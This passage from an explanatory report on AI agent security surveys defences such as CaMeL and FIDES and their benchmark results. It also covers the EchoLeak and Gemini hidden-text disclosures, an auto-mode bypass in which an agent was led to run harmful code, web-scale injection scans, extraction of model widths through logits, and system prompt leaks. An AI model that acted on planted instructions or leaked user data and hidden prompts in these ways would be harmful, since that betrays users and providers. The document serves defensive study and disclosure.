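| Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo's banking tasks, two models | 67–71% (CaMeL with its policies off) | 37.5% |

Part of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool output it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read the output before choosing how to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add exact descriptions of each tool's output before CaMeL performed reasonably.

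On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, run with no policies switched on, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Stronger models plan better, and the drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Policies separately reduce the share of tasks solved, and better planning may not fix this. When Garby and colleagues switched policies on, the share of banking tasks solved fell from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Some tasks require what a sensible policy forbids, such as paying a bill when the amount and payee come from an untrusted file. If an attacker can replace the bill, the software must either block genuine bills too or risk paying the attacker.

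In return, the policies stopped few attacks in that test. Five of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded with policies off, and none of 588 did with policies on. But the test used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations needed a tool that the plan would never contain. The policies would be more valuable against an attacker who concentrated on changing data within the plan.

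CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. A customer who pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much.

The work of writing policies is harder to estimate. A shop that added a tool for returns, for example, would have to decide who may trigger a return, which data the tool may use and where the results may go. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because that would have required extensive new policies. When AgentDyn's developers tested it, no attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed no tasks with any model.

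A policy also checks only one call at a time, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps the program's possible paths and checks them against rules, such as requiring an employee's approval before any refund. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and can revise the plan. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

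### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar ideas but keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses its next step after each tool result. FIDES labels every piece of data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). It hides untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.

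The planner can ask a reader model that has no tools about text hidden from the planner. If FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no, the planner can safely see it, because a single bit gives an attacker little room for instructions. The agent can therefore check whether an email contains a meeting request and, if so, have the reader extract the details for a calendar entry.

Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with early sales figures and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Only someone entitled to read both messages may read a reply based on both:

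{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, practical attacks got through, so hiding the text wasn't enough. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. It shares CaMeL's weakness against attacks on content. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader produce an empty summary. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may also be able to infer something from their sequence.

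### Adaptive tests of system-level defences

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested system-level defences mainly on fixed attacks. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well on the same kind of test. AutoDojo partly addresses this problem by using a language model as the attacker. The model writes a planted text, is told only how many times it worked, and revises it over six rounds. It isn't told which defence it faces.

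Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to attack, so the differences between defences are clearest.

| Defence | Where it acts | Success of a fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
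| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | System | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | System | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

The system-level defences resisted attacks better. CaMeL resisted them best, but it also reduced task completion the most. The agent remained far more useful with Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes from the user's request, and with ROPE, which blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so the ROPE results need an independent check.

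AutoDojo's success rate against CaMeL ranged from 0% to 1.8% across the five models, and it succeeded only on the travel tasks. Those successes may not be real hijackings. Garby and colleagues note that in CaMeL's original evaluation, AgentDojo counted an attack on a travel task as successful because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word.

Vague requests weakened the other defences. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task and 54.2% when the user left the action to the outside text, as a shop does when it tells its agent to deal with the mail. Progent and DRIFT stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because they often limit the agent to read-only tools when the request is vague. This restriction protects the shop but may leave the shopper's return unprocessed.

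AutoDojo's attacker is much weaker than the Google DeepMind swarm. A stronger attacker might get different results against defences that rely partly on a language model's judgement, such as Progent and DRIFT.

The experiment by Narisetty and colleagues is smaller still. They tested only Progent, with a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 user tasks, and averaged three runs. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack they wrote to deceive the model that sets Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they acknowledge that this attack may have been weak. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack worked even without a defence. All four researchers work for a company that makes security tools for agents.

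*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler system-level defence. The study put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them through the chat window, with ten attempts in each of up to 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on a model failed. The first to fail, which screened incoming messages, did so in round 39, and the last, which repeated the security rules at both ends of the prompt, in round 277. Ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt let nothing through. The team reports testing that code against 15,000 attacks, though the six runs it describes add up to 30,000.

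The finding of zero leaks is weaker than it looks because the filter and the program that scored leaks both searched for exact strings from the prompt, so both could have missed an encoded secret. Most of the study's authors work for Swept AI, which sells such testing. The study supports using this kind of filter only against careless or direct disclosure.

### What customers can set themselves

The shop can get some of CaMeL's benefit without adopting it. It could replace its general order-lookup tool with one that takes the sender's address from the mail system and returns only that sender's orders. A deceived model then could not look up anyone else's orders. The table lists this and other limits, and who must configure each.

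| Setting | What it limits | Who must configure it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool permissions | The records and actions within the agent's reach | The customer |
| Confirmation of actions | Emails, payments or deletions that nobody has approved | The customer switches it on; staff or end users answer |
| Blocked outbound connections | Where stolen data can go | The customer |
| Sandbox without passwords or keys | What harmful code can damage or steal | The customer, or the developer who runs the agent |
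| Labels and policies, as in FIDES | Untrusted data reaching sensitive tools, and private data leaving | The customer's developers; tool suppliers can provide labels |
| Auto mode | Tool calls that a classifier judges dangerous | Anthropic builds it; the customer decides whether to use it |

Auto mode did well in Anthropic's browser tests, but a later attack shows why the other settings are still needed. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then found an attack that he says gets past it 80% of the time by leading the agent to run harmful code. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

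Strictly, this wasn't prompt injection, because the agent never followed planted instructions, but the remedy is the same. Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment such as a virtual machine), restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe option if an agent might attract an attacker.

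FIDES is available too, but only as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in May as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. A developer has to switch it on, label each source of data and specify what each sensitive tool will accept. If the developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats that tool's output as trusted and public. If the shop's mail tool had no label, FIDES would treat a stranger's email as trusted, and nothing would warn the staff.

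Tool suppliers can do some of this work. GitHub's tool server can label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as private, if the customer requests labels in its settings. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, can enforce policies on some of that server's tools if the user turns on an experimental option. To add another supplier's server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone must describe each tool's output, write a function that passes the labels on, and write or choose a policy.

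Confirmation requests are easier to set up, but they depend on people reading them. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire users and that attackers can manipulate the person who answers. Microsoft's design uses the labels to ask less often, for example only when a message would reach someone who couldn't already read its contents. In the shop, an employee who had to approve every reply would soon do so without looking, but would be more likely to read a request that appeared only when a reply contained another customer's order.

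## How Microsoft and Google handled two reported flaws

A customer that builds its own agent can restrict the agent's tools, but one that buys a finished assistant depends much more on the provider to recognise and repair flaws. In 2025, Microsoft and Google each received a report that a stranger could manipulate the company's assistant by sending the user a message. Microsoft rated its flaw critical and repaired it, while Google declined to treat the one reported to it as a security flaw.

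### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions and drafts text inside Office programs such as Outlook and Teams. To answer an employee, it searches the emails and files the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a research team at Aim Security, found that a stranger could exploit this search by sending the employee a single email. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, text planted in the email could make Copilot send confidential material to the attacker's server. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak.

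Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee only had to use Copilot normally. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and could have obtained material from any internal messages and files that Copilot could read for that employee. The only visible sign might have been what looked like a broken image in Copilot's answer.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, finished the patch in May. On June 11, Aim Labs published its findings and Microsoft issued an advisory under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10.

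Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also could not apply the fix sooner or test it. GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists Copilot as a service that only its provider hosts and has a dash in place of an affected version number.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers could do little to check this, because the attack left few visible signs and Microsoft ran the service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. They know of no company that lost data through it.

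### The layers EchoLeak got through

Seven weeks after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, which does not mention EchoLeak. Microsoft describes three layers:

- **Prevention:** carefully written system prompts, and Spotlighting.
- **Detection:** Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for injected instructions.
- **Limiting the damage:** access controls, fixed blocks on known ways of leaking data, and requests for the user's approval.

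Microsoft also divides defences into *probabilistic* ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences but says they aren't always possible.

EchoLeak got through one probabilistic defence and two deterministic ones. A classifier missed the attacker's email, which read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one format. A browser rule let Copilot's answers load content only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that could relay data to the attacker.

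Under Microsoft's definition, a deterministic defence is guaranteed only to stop "a particular attack". The link filter worked as programmed, but its programmers had not covered every form of link. Microsoft says it had blocked a similar leak through images after a report from the researcher Johann Rehberger, and that it looks for variants whenever it repairs such a flaw. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

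Copilot's access controls offered little protection by default, because Copilot could read whatever the employee could. A customer could have reduced the possible loss by labelling its most sensitive files and barring Copilot from summarising them. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside text separate from internal documents in the model's input. One method they suggest is to mark the outside text. This resembles Spotlighting, which performed poorly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. At the time, Microsoft listed its stricter system, FIDES, only as research.

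### Hidden text in Google Gemini

The security company FireTail told Google about a flaw in Gemini on September 18, 2025, according to BeyondMachines. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at FireTail, had found that Gemini could read certain characters that calendar and mail programs don't display. A stranger could therefore send an invitation that looked normal to its recipient but contained hidden text for Gemini. Researchers call this technique "ASCII smuggling".

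In one harmless test, the calendar showed a plain title while Gemini told the user the meeting was optional. Other tests replaced the organiser's name and the meeting link in Gemini's account of the event. Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, gave two main reasons for concern. People trust Gemini as a personal assistant, so a false organiser is more convincing when Gemini reports it. Gemini can also read the invitation before the recipient accepts it.

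Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means deceiving a person. It added that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*.

Google's first reason fits what Markopoulos demonstrated. His tests made Gemini repeat false information and recommend a malicious site, so a person still had to believe the information and act on it. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) warned that hidden text could tell Gemini to search an inbox for sensitive information, but the tests it describes didn't include this.

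The second reason is weaker. People can read and judge a visible lie, but a Gemini user would have no reason to suspect that the invitation contained hidden text. Removing the invisible characters would stop this scam, though not ordinary ones. Grok and DeepSeek did not resist the technique, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude did, so some of Google's competitors had evidently found some protection practical.

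Google does not appear to have reversed its decision publicly. In April, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google reproduces and catalogues publicly disclosed attacks to make sure they don't affect its products, but he did not mention hidden characters. Google runs Gemini on its own servers, so it could have changed how Gemini handles these characters without announcing it.

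### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

The two companies' published rules are similar, even though their decisions look like opposite policies. In its severity table for AI flaws, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without any interaction from the user. The rating drops to "important" if the user has to click. If the attacker can only influence the model's answer, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. EchoLeak clearly fits the critical rating, while Microsoft might well have treated a false meeting organiser as a content-related issue.

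Google published its own rules 18 days after FireTail's report, when it launched a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in its AI products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that people should report content concerns through each product's feedback function. According to SecurityWeek, the programme does cover attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without approval. It covers phishing only in narrow circumstances, such as when an attacker plants lasting code on a Google-branded site that other users will see.

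Both companies therefore classify an injection mainly by its outcome. Microsoft sensibly reasons that people put text into a model's input to influence its output. If every such influence counted as a vulnerability, the term would cover most of what the product does. But an outcome depends on the tools the assistant has at the time. Hidden text that can only make the assistant misstate an organiser's name today might make it send an email after the provider adds a feature, so the provider would have to reassess old reports whenever it expands the product. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes more generally that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

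The provider makes this judgement about its own product, subject to any legal reporting duties. Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws that its table doesn't cover and to change its classifications at any time. A researcher who disagrees can publish the findings, as FireTail did, but cannot fix the flaw.

| | EchoLeak | Hidden text in Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided its status | Microsoft, which rated it critical | Google, which called it social engineering |
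| Who could repair it | Microsoft | Google |
| What customers could do | Restrict or switch off Copilot, had they known | Disconnect Gemini from mail and calendars |
| When customers could learn of it | About five months after the report | About three weeks after the report |
| Exposure after the report | About four months | No announced end |

Customers could learn about the flaw Google left unrepaired in Gemini much sooner than about the one Microsoft repaired in Copilot. Microsoft and Aim Labs had a good reason to stay silent, since publishing in January would have told criminals about an attack that still worked. But a law firm that would have switched Copilot off for four months did not know it had a reason to. Gemini's customers knew enough to make that kind of choice. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that FireTail advised them to consider switching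 off Gemini's automatic access to their mail and calendars. Doing so would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

### Why the attacks return after a patch

An attacker needs a way to get text to the assistant, a model that follows the text, and some harmful result. The quickest repairs usually block one way of delivering the text or one harmful result. They leave the model as easy to deceive as before, so another researcher can look for a different route.

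Gavish describes how Google combines quick repairs with slower ones. For the quick repairs, which Google calls "point fixes", engineers can change a central set of rules, for instance to block a pattern of text or require the user's confirmation. For the slower ones, Google retrains Gemini and its classifiers on variants of each new attack, much as it trained Gemini 2.5. Gavish says attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but he gives no figures.

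The security company SafeBreach has shown that attackers can find a new route for prompt injection after a provider repairs a flaw. In 2025, its researchers hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations, and Google added defences. In June 2026, they got past those defences with messages that reached Gemini as notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. SafeBreach (2026) reports that the new attacks could control smart home devices, start video streams and alter the assistant's long-term memory. Google again made repairs before the researchers published their findings, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026). Google's response suggests that it treats injection as a serious security problem when the assistant performs an unauthorised action.

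Microsoft has also had to repair Copilot again since EchoLeak. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft used much the same wording for EchoLeak. It had already repaired the later flaw and said it published the notice only for transparency. The description is too brief to show whether the two attacks were related, and customers would learn little from it except that a leak had been possible.

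A block can last longer if it prevents a whole type of outcome. If Copilot's answers could never load anything from the internet, an attacker could not use that channel, however he worded his email. But users would lose images and previews, and the attacker could still try other channels. Like NIST, Microsoft advises organisations to design their systems assuming that injection will happen.

### An ordinary software flaw in Claude for Chrome

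Some flaws in AI products are much simpler to fix. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension still in beta in July 2026, lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser. On May 21, 2026, the company Manifold Security told Anthropic that another extension on the same computer could imitate a user's click to start one of nine preset tasks. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

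By default, the user would still have to approve the task. If he had turned on the "Act without asking" setting, the task would run without his approval. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on.

Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker supplied no text to the model. The model received a genuine instruction that Anthropic had written, and the extension failed to check who had triggered it. The attack worked whichever Claude model the user chose. According to Manifold, one line of code would reject every simulated click. That would fix this flaw completely, whereas prompt injection has no complete fix, but users would remain exposed to other flaws in the extension.

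Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report that "remains open pending a complete fix". In response to the earlier report, it had limited other extensions to the nine preset tasks, so they could no longer give Claude any instruction they liked. Manifold also reported that the extension could start in a mode that skipped all permission checks if its internal address contained a certain setting. Anthropic closed this second report as informative because only the extension could create that address, and only for tasks that the user had already allowed to run unattended.

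Before June 9, Anthropic marked the internal report meant to cover the repair as resolved. The remedy was simple, but Manifold found the same code in the version of July 7. As of July 14, nearly eight weeks after the flaw was reported, Anthropic had issued no public response or CVE number.

In this case, however, outsiders could check, because the extension runs on the user's computer. The Hacker News downloaded the current version and confirmed that both weaknesses were still there. Nobody outside Microsoft or Google can inspect Copilot or Gemini this way. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised users to turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they didn't trust, and consider disabling Claude for Chrome on computers that handle sensitive mail.

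### Attempts on the open web and confirmed losses

Researchers found all of these flaws before any known criminal use. To find out what attackers were doing, Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes searching for typical phrases, having Gemini classify the results, and then checking them by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

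The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A few were meant to steal data, and others to make an assistant delete a user's files. Google considered most of them crude and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The company suggests that criminals had found injection harder and less reliable than other attacks, but expects this to change as agents become more capable.

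Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying number, so the rise could represent a few pages or many. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything that requires a login.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an independent study by Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display. Some targeted customer-support agents like the shop's, and others targeted software that screens job applicants.

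Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 tests on 13 models, which followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of tests. Smaller models that received a page as plain text complied most often, and models complied less often when the page kept its structure. Even an agent that reads thousands of pages a day would seldom meet an injection by chance. But an attacker can target pages that agents are likely to visit, so the average across the web is a poor measure of the risk from a targeted attack.

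Later reports describe attacks with more openly criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

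There is much less evidence of actual loss. Google counted hostile pages but didn't report victims or amounts lost, while Khodayari and colleagues measured compliance in their own experiments. Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak. These findings don't show that indirect injection has already caused large losses, or that losses are negligible, because a successful attack may leave no sign for the victim to report.

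Microsoft's account of hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites includes a hypothetical example. A finance chief clicks one, and weeks later her AI assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier. Her company signs a contract worth millions. Even if the supplier turned out to be a poor choice, she would probably blame an ordinary business mistake.

Neither web scan covered private email, which EchoLeak used and which an attacker would use against the shop. In July 2026, Microsoft Defender for Office 365 began checking incoming email for prompt injections and quarantining messages that it confidently identified as attacks. According to Microsoft's notice (2026), only customers with Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 subscriptions get this protection. The notice doesn't include the number of such emails Microsoft had found.

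## Recovering parameters and hidden instructions through a model's interface

The flaws in Copilot and Gemini mainly endangered their users. In early 2024, OpenAI and Google dealt with a flaw that exposed their own property by letting anyone with an account work out part of some of their models from the numbers the service returned. Both companies changed their interfaces in response, but no comparable fix exists for system prompts, which outsiders now publish within hours of a model's release.

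### What researchers recovered in 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They targeted the final layer, the table of numbers that turns a model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. They also measured each model's *width*, the number of values in that internal state. Providers often keep the width secret because it gives a clue to the model's total size.

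| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The team extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, which OpenAI has since retired. It did not extract the layer from the other models because it wanted to protect their parameters.

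OpenAI also asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimated width of 4,096 for another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had measured about 4,600 but suspected that errors had inflated the figure, so they chose the nearest power of two because model designers usually use powers of two for width. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer of such a model would hold about 410 million parameters, or 6% of the total.

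The attack could not recover the other 94%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the final layer, because the earlier layers are not linear and the same algebra doesn't work on them. They also found no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. Finlayson and colleagues agreed that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

### How scores reveal the width

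At each step, a model condenses the text so far into an internal vector, a list of numbers *h*. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix *W*, the final layer, to get a list of scores *s*, one for each token:

*s* = *Wh*

Suppose a toy model has 3 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 10 tokens. *W* then has 10 rows and 3 columns. Every prompt produces 10 scores, but the 3 internal numbers determine them all.

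Take three prompts whose internal vectors are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the other two. Any fourth vector must then be some combination of the three, for example:

*h*₄ = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃

Multiplying by *W* preserves the combination, so the fourth list of scores follows the same pattern:

*s*₄ = 2*s*₁ − *s*₂ + *s*₃

An outsider never sees the vectors, but can notice that the fourth list and every later one are combinations of the first three. Only three lists are independent, so the model's width is 3. In a commercial model the count goes into the thousands, and rounding errors make it slightly less clear where it stops.

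The same lists reveal most of *W*, but not all, because a second model with its three internal numbers mixed differently and its matrix adjusted to compensate would produce identical scores. Nine numbers describe the mixing, so the scores determine only 21 of the 30 degrees of freedom in *W*.

### How OpenAI and Google closed most of the leak

OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, as log-probabilities. But it also offered *logit bias*, a setting that raises or lowers the score of a chosen token, for instance to stop the model using a certain word. Together, the two features revealed enough to reconstruct the complete lists of scores.

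OpenAI kept both features but stopped logit bias from changing the log-probabilities customers saw. Logit bias still influenced which token the model chose. A user in the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to March 3, 2024. Carlini and colleagues had suggested a similar restriction because having both features made their attack ten times cheaper. They report that Google also introduced defences, but don't say which.

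Some honest customers lost a useful tool. The developer in the forum thread had relied on logit bias to get the probabilities of particular tokens, which helps a program compare the possible answers to a multiple-choice question.

Customers also lost an inexpensive way to detect changes made by their provider. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a model's final layer works as a signature. If the model's scores change but its signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A completely new signature suggests that the provider has retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues thought this benefit outweighed the harm to providers, and saw no need for the interfaces to change.

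The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. A customer with logit bias can still see which token scores highest, and the best method Carlini and colleagues found that relies only on this took about 15 times as many queries per score. Removing logit bias would have stopped every method known at the time, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the format of answers. OpenAI still offers it on some models.

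Providers could make even this partial repair only because customers were buying text, and very few of them needed the full scores. A provider can withhold the scores without changing the model's answers, but it still has to give customers the answers, and those are enough for distillation.

### What later work has recovered

*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still return log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens. Ellis, Wang and colleagues therefore overstate how much further providers have restricted access since 2024. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), they believe that most commercial providers have removed logit bias and return a log-probability only for the token the model chose.

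Even under the stricter conditions, Ellis and colleagues could estimate a model's width from the scores, then use response times to estimate its number of layers and parameters. On 32 open models, whose true dimensions are public, their width estimates were off by 23% on average, and four were exactly right. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even given an accurate width.

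Producing these rough figures took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically around 400 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, while Carlini and colleagues needed at most $800 to find a width exactly. The new method recovers no parameters, and the team did not try it on a commercial model. Even hiding every score wouldn't keep a model's size secret. Ellis and colleagues describe work by Li, who estimates size from how many obscure facts a model knows, using only its answers.

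Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found a subtler leak in October. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the 2024 methods could recover only the differences between scores. But computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so when software adds a logit bias, the rounding depends on the size of the original score and can change which token wins. Chen and Gong used this rounding to recover original scores from the chosen tokens alone. They also extracted the complete final layer of a small model with a 512-token vocabulary and 64 internal numbers, up to the same kind of mixing as in the toy example.

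The repair has almost no downside. The leak disappears if the software subtracts the highest score from all the others before adding the bias, and in Chen and Gong's tests the model still chose the same tokens.

### Why system prompts keep leaking

In early September 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published more than 275,000 characters of instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 within hours of its release, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026). Anthropic itself had published about 27,000 characters.

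In November, Pliny published the instructions for Fable 5.2 in little more than two hours. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) puts their length at 953,659 characters, of which Anthropic's own version contained about 3%. Most of the text covered tools and skills rather than rules for conversation. Definitions of 128 tools took up about 330,000 characters, and manuals for 44 skills, such as booking a restaurant table by phone, took up another 428,000. The article includes no confirmation from Anthropic, and a model can garble its instructions when it repeats them, so the published text may contain errors.

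Outsiders can learn a lot about a product from its system prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares successive versions to follow Anthropic's design decisions. For example, the Fable 5.0 prompt allowed bullet points only when the user asked for them or the content made them essential, while the 5.1 prompt also allows them when they are helpful. The tool definitions would probably interest a competitor more, since they describe what the product can do.

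Anthropic could not fix the leak of hidden instructions the way OpenAI fixed the leak of scores. The model uses the system prompt to compute every token of its reply, so any instruction that can affect an answer can also appear in one. Training a model not to reveal its instructions gives no more of a guarantee than training it to resist prompt injection, and a filter that blocks exact copies of the prompt may miss a translation or a summary.

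Users can also discover a rule without seeing its wording. If the shop told its support agent to offer 10% off to anyone who threatened to cancel, some shoppers would discover the discount by making that threat. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that attackers will almost certainly be able to work out many of a product's restrictions just by using it.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how an attacker could also use token scores to reconstruct a hidden prompt. Restricting access to the scores makes this harder, but the prompt can still leak through the model's ordinary text output.

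### Secrets, prices and access rules

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that "system prompt leakage" has become "hidden context exposure", which covers anything in the model's input that users aren't meant to see. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* says this includes tool descriptions and the internal documents a product retrieves, and tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it.

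In its 2025 entry, OWASP argued that disclosure is usually not the real problem. It gave the example of a bank whose system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who reads the prompt gains very little if the bank's software enforces the limit. But if only the model enforces it, a customer can exceed the limit by persuading the model to make an exception, even without reading the prompt.

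For the shop, the same reasoning leads to different arrangements for different kinds of information:

| In the system prompt | What happens if it leaks | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Password for the order database | An outsider may be able to log in | Store it in the software that runs the tool |
| Lowest price the agent may accept | Shoppers bargain down to it | Software checks each offer and answers yes or no |
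| Rule that only the buyer may see an order | Little, but a deceived model may break the rule anyway | The order tool checks who is asking |
| Tone of voice and returns policy | Almost nothing | Leave it in the prompt |

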